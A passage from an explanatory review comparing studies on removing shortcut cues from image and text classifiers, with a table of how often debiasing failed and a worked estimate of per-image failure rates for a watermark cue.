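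Mistakes in the edits can undo much of the benefit. When Alavi randomised the backgrounds of the bird photographs but pasted in a bird of the wrong class, with the old label, in 5% of cases, worst-group accuracy fell from 93% to 63%. Automatic image editing rarely damaged the bird or car, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the background to the other type. Training on such edits improved worst-group accuracy on five of six benchmarks, but by much less than exact edits did where both were available. On the sixth, CelebA, it fell from 45% to 43%.

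### The counts side by side

The last column of the table shows how many cases did not improve. Each row counts something different, so averaging them would be meaningless.

| Study | Change | Measure | Unit | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Berens | Rebalancing | Gap between balanced and inverted AUROC | Dataset | 0 of 3 |
| Hinns and Martens | Adding some pictures from unusual settings | Importance of the person in saliency maps | Class | 0 of 3 |
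| Yang and colleagues | Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned pictures | Accuracy gap with and without the cue | Dataset | 2 of 3 |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Retraining on balanced text | Effect of removing the patterns | Version of retraining | 0 of 3, but over a third of the effect remained |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Reweighting | Agreement with the targeted cue | Task | 0 of 6 |
| Ravichander and colleagues | Reweighting | Agreement with the hidden cue | Task | 6 of 6, all worse |
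| *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* | Undersampling by one cue | Accuracy drop for the other cue | Cue | 2 of 2, both worse |
| *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* | Undersampling by both cues | Accuracy drop for each cue | Cue | 0 of 2 |
| Alavi | Randomising four of eight cues | Accuracy when only the other cues mislead | Group of pictures | 15 of 15, of which 11 were significantly worse |
| Alavi | Automatic image editing | Worst-group accuracy | Benchmark | 1 of 6 |

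None of these studies reports how often networks still rely on the shortcut in individual images. DeGrave's comparison of saliency maps for 21 X-rays comes closest, but it examines how the maps look rather than how the networks respond to the markers.

Measuring the failure rate for individual pictures would require running the random-patch test on every test picture before and after debiasing. Suppose that the watermark initially changes the output more than any of 20 random patches does in 600 of 1,000 pictures, and that it still does so in 90 of those 600 after retraining. The failure rate is then 15%. Even if the watermark no longer mattered, it would still have the largest effect by chance in about 29 of the 600, so the true rate would be nearer 10%.

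A failure rate from a single experiment would apply to one cue, one dataset and one way of changing the data. A general figure would need the same test on many datasets with natural confounds, and several training runs on each. It should also include how much the model still relies on the cue in each picture, because debiasing that cuts a watermark's effect by two-thirds may still count as a failure.
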